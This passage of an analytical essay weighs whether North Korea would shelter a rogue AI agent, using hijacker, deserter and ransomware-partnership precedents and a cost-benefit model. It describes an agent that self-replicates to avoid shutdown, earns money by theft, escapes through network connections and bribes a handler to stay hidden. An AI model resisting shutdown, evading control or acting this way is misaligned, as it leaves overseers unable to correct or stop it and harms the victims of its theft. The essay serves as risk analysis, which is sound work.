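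A Thai court acquitted Tanaka of using $9,000 in counterfeit bills, according to The Japan Times' *Thailand may allow extradition of Red Army fugitive* (1999), so the case is weak evidence that he was a counterfeiter. But North Korean diplomats were driving him out of Cambodia while police chased them, which is stronger evidence that the state was willing to protect him. Thailand later sent him to Japan, where a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison for the hijacking.

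Sheltering the hijackers has done North Korea little harm. The United States put the country on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1988, mainly because of the bombing of a Korean airliner, removed it in 2008 and restored it in 2017. The US State Department complained in its *Country Report on Terrorism 2022* that four hijackers still lived there, and repeated this in the next year's edition, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Maintains North Korea's 'State Sponsor of Terrorism' Designation*. They were also there in 2008, so Washington evidently did not consider them reason enough to keep the country on the list. One of the four, Shiro Akagi, apparently died in September 2026, aged 78.

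### American deserters and Travis King

Four American soldiers deserted to North Korea between 1962 and 1965. The state cast them as American villains in propaganda films and had some of them teach English. Charles Jenkins, who crossed in January 1965, later described constant minders and forced study of Kim Il Sung's writings. In 1966 the four asked for asylum at the Soviet embassy, which turned them away. Jenkins left in 2004 to join his wife, a Japanese woman whom North Korean agents had abducted in 1978. The other three died in North Korea.

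North Korea has not kept every foreigner who crossed into the country. In July 2023 an American private, Travis King, ran across the border during a tour of the demilitarised zone. State media said he wanted refuge from mistreatment and racism in the US Army. North Korea expelled him after 71 days. It never explained why, but King was a junior soldier who knew few secrets, and the state had already published his alleged complaints.

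These cases are a biased sample, because outsiders mostly know about the guests whom North Korea chose to display or who later got out. Still, they suggest North Korea will accept an uninvited guest and look for a use for him later. They are weaker evidence that it would shelter anyone it could not command. The hijackers probably came closest to being beyond its command in their first two years, when they still argued with their teachers every day, but even then they could not leave.

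### Russian-speaking criminals as partners

North Korea's hackers also deal with criminals whom the state does not control. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) reports that the hackers have worked with foreign criminals, especially Russian-speaking ones, since the 2010s, and that at least two North Korean groups had deepened these ties by 2025. It describes the partners as criminal organisations, not as arms of the Russian state.

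Since at least February 2025, the North Korean group Moonstone Sleet has leased ransomware from Qilin, a Russia-based gang, and used it on several victims, including an American healthcare provider. The group gets a working tool without having to build one, and Qilin presumably takes a share of any ransom, as gangs that lease out ransomware usually do.

Andariel, a spying unit that funds its operations with ransomware, had a closer relationship with another gang, Play. In 2024 Andariel broke into a victim's network and prepared it for Play's ransomware. Play does not offer its software openly, so the MSMT thinks the two groups probably cooperated. Andariel probably received a share of the money in return for the access.

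North Koreans also tried to sell a gang called Stormous some data stolen from NASA, the government of the United Arab Emirates and several companies. The MSMT does not say whether Stormous bought it.

Either side could walk away from these dealings, and neither had to give the other access to its computers. The table compares these dealings with those involving the guests.

| Outsiders | What North Korea gained | How closely it held them |
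|---|---|---|
| Japanese hijackers, from 1970 | Propaganda and, allegedly, helpers for abductions and spying | A closed compound, with a handler for work abroad |
| American deserters, from 1962 | Film actors, English teachers and propaganda | Minders and compulsory study |
| Travis King, 2023 | A statement against the US Army | Custody for 71 days, then expulsion |
| Ransomware gangs, 2024 and 2025 | Leased tools, partners and possible buyers | Not at all |

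North Korea was therefore willing to house outsiders it controlled and to trade with others it didn't. A rogue agent on a North Korean server would be inside the country but outside the state's control, and none of these cases is a precedent for that.

### What a rogue agent would need

In 2024 METR, the organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves and keep running without human control. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, such an agent must be able to earn money, obtain computers, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when someone tries to stop it.

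*The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It estimates that autonomous replication would require agents that can handle tasks lasting weeks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would have reached about 37 hours, or nearly a working week, by December 2026 and would reach almost four working weeks by August 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and an agent that fails half the time might not survive long. But the remaining gap is small enough that a state could soon have to decide whether to shelter such an agent.

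Cryptocurrency would make it easier for an agent to cover its own costs. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources, because people readily accept it for goods and services. An agent with stolen coins could rent servers directly, whereas North Korea usually has to find a broker who will exchange the coins for yuan.

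The agent would also need protection from being shut down, but it could get that without a host state by copying itself to many computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that there is no single off switch once an agent starts replicating beyond the computers it began on. The paper also says that an agent acting on its own initiative faces more barriers than one that people deliberately set loose, so the first rogue agents may not be able to spread this way.

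An agent that can rent servers anywhere has little reason to give Pyongyang a large share of its income, and an agent too weak to survive without help has less to offer. Competition among copies would further discourage such deals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that copies that make money more efficiently will displace the others, and a copy that pays North Korea half its income would grow more slowly than one that pays ordinary rent. North Korea would therefore mostly attract agents that can earn money but that other countries have become good at finding.

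Such an agent might offer money, access to companies' networks, and knowledge of software flaws that nobody else had found. But much of this overlaps with what North Korean hackers already do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI outside human control could use North Korea's methods, financing its copies through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It would then be competing with TraderTraitor to steal from the same exchanges, and sometimes to sell stolen coins to the same buyers.

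### Shelter and three other arrangements

If North Korea knowingly sheltered an AI agent, the agent would pay for computers or protection, perhaps in cryptocurrency. The arrangement would last only while both sides expected to gain from it.

Neither side could enforce the deal. For example, if the agent pays $4 million a month and the hosts expect it to stay ten more months, they expect to receive $40 million. If it keeps the keys to $60 million on their server, they would gain more by taking the keys and ending the deal. A careful agent would keep most of its money and a spare copy of itself elsewhere, but then the hosts would have less power to make it behave.

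North Korea could instead deal with an agent remotely, as it does with Qilin. An agent running on rented servers in Europe might sell stolen passwords to Andariel, or pay a North Korean to appear on a video call that requires a human face. Each side would risk only the current deal. The North Koreans might not know that their partner was an AI, because criminals who meet online rarely check who they are dealing with. This arrangement would require the fewest changes to how North Korean hackers work.

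The state could also seize the agent and use a copy of it. This is closest to what happened to the hijackers, who lived as guests while teachers tried to change their beliefs. The teaching took about two years and worked partly because the hijackers had nowhere else to go. Retraining an AI model might be faster, but an agent with copies abroad could keep operating without the copy in Pyongyang.

Finally, North Korea could host an agent without knowing it. Few computers inside the country connect to the internet, so an agent would find more opportunities on the foreign servers that North Korean hackers rent or break into. The MSMT says that Russian nationals run many of the mixers and exchanges the hackers depend on, often through hosting companies in the Netherlands, Germany and Scandinavia. A rogue agent would probably look for the same kind of host, one that does little to check its customers,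 and could end up on a server that North Korean hackers also use. Of these arrangements, this is the easiest to imagine happening by accident, because it needs no decision by the state.

### How the risk changes the answer

The host's choice comes down to whether the agent's money and information are worth more than the damage it might do. Let *Y* be the agent's yearly income, *s* the share it hands over, *I* the value of its information, *C* the cost of hosting and watching it, *p* the chance of a disaster in a given year, and *L* the loss if that happens. The expected yearly gain is then

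*sY* + *I* − *C* − *pL*.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The agent earns $100 million a year and gives North Korea half, its information is worth $10 million, and hosting it costs $5 million. North Korea gains $55 million before counting the risk. The table shows the expected gain or loss after counting the risk.

| Chance of disaster in a year | Disaster costs $200 million | Disaster costs $1 billion | Disaster costs $5 billion |
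|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$53 million | +$45 million | +$5 million |
| 5% | +$45 million | +$5 million | −$195 million |
| 20% | +$15 million | −$145 million | −$945 million |

The agent's income is the same in every cell, but the result ranges from a comfortable profit to a loss of almost $1 billion. To break even in the worst case, the agent would have to earn about $2 billion a year, 20 times the income assumed here. Anyone who is confident about whether North Korea would shelter an agent must therefore be fairly confident about the last term, for which there is almost no evidence.

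North Korea could plausibly lose $1 billion if attacks on Chinese companies led Beijing to act against launderers and IT workers. The MSMT estimates that the IT workers alone earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agent could also copy secret files or empty the wallets of the crew that hosts it.

If a copied model on the same servers would bring in $40 million with little extra risk, the agent's advantage falls from $55 million to $15 million. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the highest acceptable chance of one therefore falls from 5.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

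Kim Jong Un may not weigh regime security against money. If he thought an agent could reveal where he sleeps or help someone organise against him, he would presumably refuse it however much money it made. In the formula, the loss would be so large that *p* would have to be almost zero for him to accept the agent. The surest way to lower *p* is to disconnect the agent from the internet, but then it couldn't steal and would lose most of its income.

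### The case for shelter

The best argument that North Korea would shelter an agent is that it has little left to lose with most countries. It already faces heavy sanctions and still houses men whom Japan has wanted for more than 50 years. If the United States and its allies demanded that it hand over an agent, they would have few new penalties to threaten. WannaCry also harmed Russia and China without any visible consequences for North Korea, so officials may have concluded that their partners forgive accidents.

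North Korea's protection could also become more valuable. If other governments made hosting companies check their customers and shut down suspicious agents, an agent would have fewer places to run. North Korea, which ignores foreign courts, could then charge a high price for shelter. It was attractive to the hijackers for a similar reason, since they would have gone to prison almost anywhere else. An agent could make contact online without being invited and offer a payment as proof of its value.

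An offer like this might also appeal to the state because it would not have to trust the agent with much. The state could start with one server outside the country, accept some money, and stop at the first sign of trouble. North Korea treated the hijackers similarly. It gave them a comfortable life first and real assignments only years later.

This case is reasonable but limited, because it is strongest for an arrangement that barely differs from selling a service. An agent would count as sheltered if it ran on a foreign server under a false name and had a North Korean contact who deliberately ignored what it did. The state would provide little except secrecy and perhaps help with payments, and the agent could get both from ordinary criminals.

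### The case against shelter

North Korea controlled the hijackers through the food, clothes and transport the party gave them, and it has leverage over IT workers abroad because their families are at home. An agent needs only computers and a connection, and other copies of it may already have both, so turning off one server might not punish it.

The agent would need an outside connection to be useful, and it could also leave through that connection. A hijacker who crossed a frozen river at night was still in North Korea, but an agent that can reach an exchange in Dubai can also send a copy of itself to a server there, along with anything it has learned about its hosts.

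North Korea itself would be a poor refuge for an agent because its internet access is so limited. Its main block has only 1,024 public internet addresses, while one large university can have tens of thousands, and its traffic goes mainly through China and Russia. In early 2022, one American hacker repeatedly knocked many of the country's few public websites offline. A California court couldn't reach an agent running in Pyongyang, but Chinese or Russian companies could cut its connection, and foreign investigators watching such a small network would have a good chance of noticing it.

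State control of internet access would limit an agent in North Korea more than bandwidth would. A 200-gigabyte model would take about four and a half hours to download at 100 megabits per second, and someone could also carry it across the border on a disk. Once running, the agent would mostly exchange short commands and replies. But the state decides who may go online and watches them, so an official would have to take responsibility for giving the agent access.

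Placing the agent on a server in China or Russia would solve the connection problem but increase the diplomatic risk, because the host state could discover that North Korea had put an uncontrolled hacking program on its territory. China has tolerated North Korean workers who steal from foreigners, but those workers have managers who can order them to stop.

The case against shelter is stronger, at least for an agent inside the country that the leadership knows about. It explains why North Korea let in hijackers but would hesitate over an agent, while the case for shelter mostly shows that foreign pressure wouldn't stop North Korea from sheltering one. The case against shelter would be weaker if the agent could do something no copied model could, such as reliably steal billions of dollars, or if North Korea could confine the agent without making it useless.

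### A manager who says nothing

The leadership may never get to decide whether to shelter an agent. North Korean crews have quotas, and some units have to raise money for their own expenses, as Andariel does through ransomware. If a team manager in Shenyang discovered an unfamiliar agent on one of his rented servers, it might offer him $20,000 a month to leave it alone, which would cover two workers' usual quotas.

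His incentives differ from the state's. He gets the money or the credit for it, while most of the damage from an attack on a Chinese company would fall on other crews and on the government. If his superiors found out, they might punish him and his family. He could reduce the risk of discovery by reporting the payments as freelance income, which his superiors can't easily check.

This is speculation, and North Korea has minders and secret police partly to prevent such private arrangements. The minders and police know how to look for a worker who plans to defect or keeps money for himself, but they would find it harder to notice a team that meets its quota every month with the help of an agent that nobody in Pyongyang knows about.
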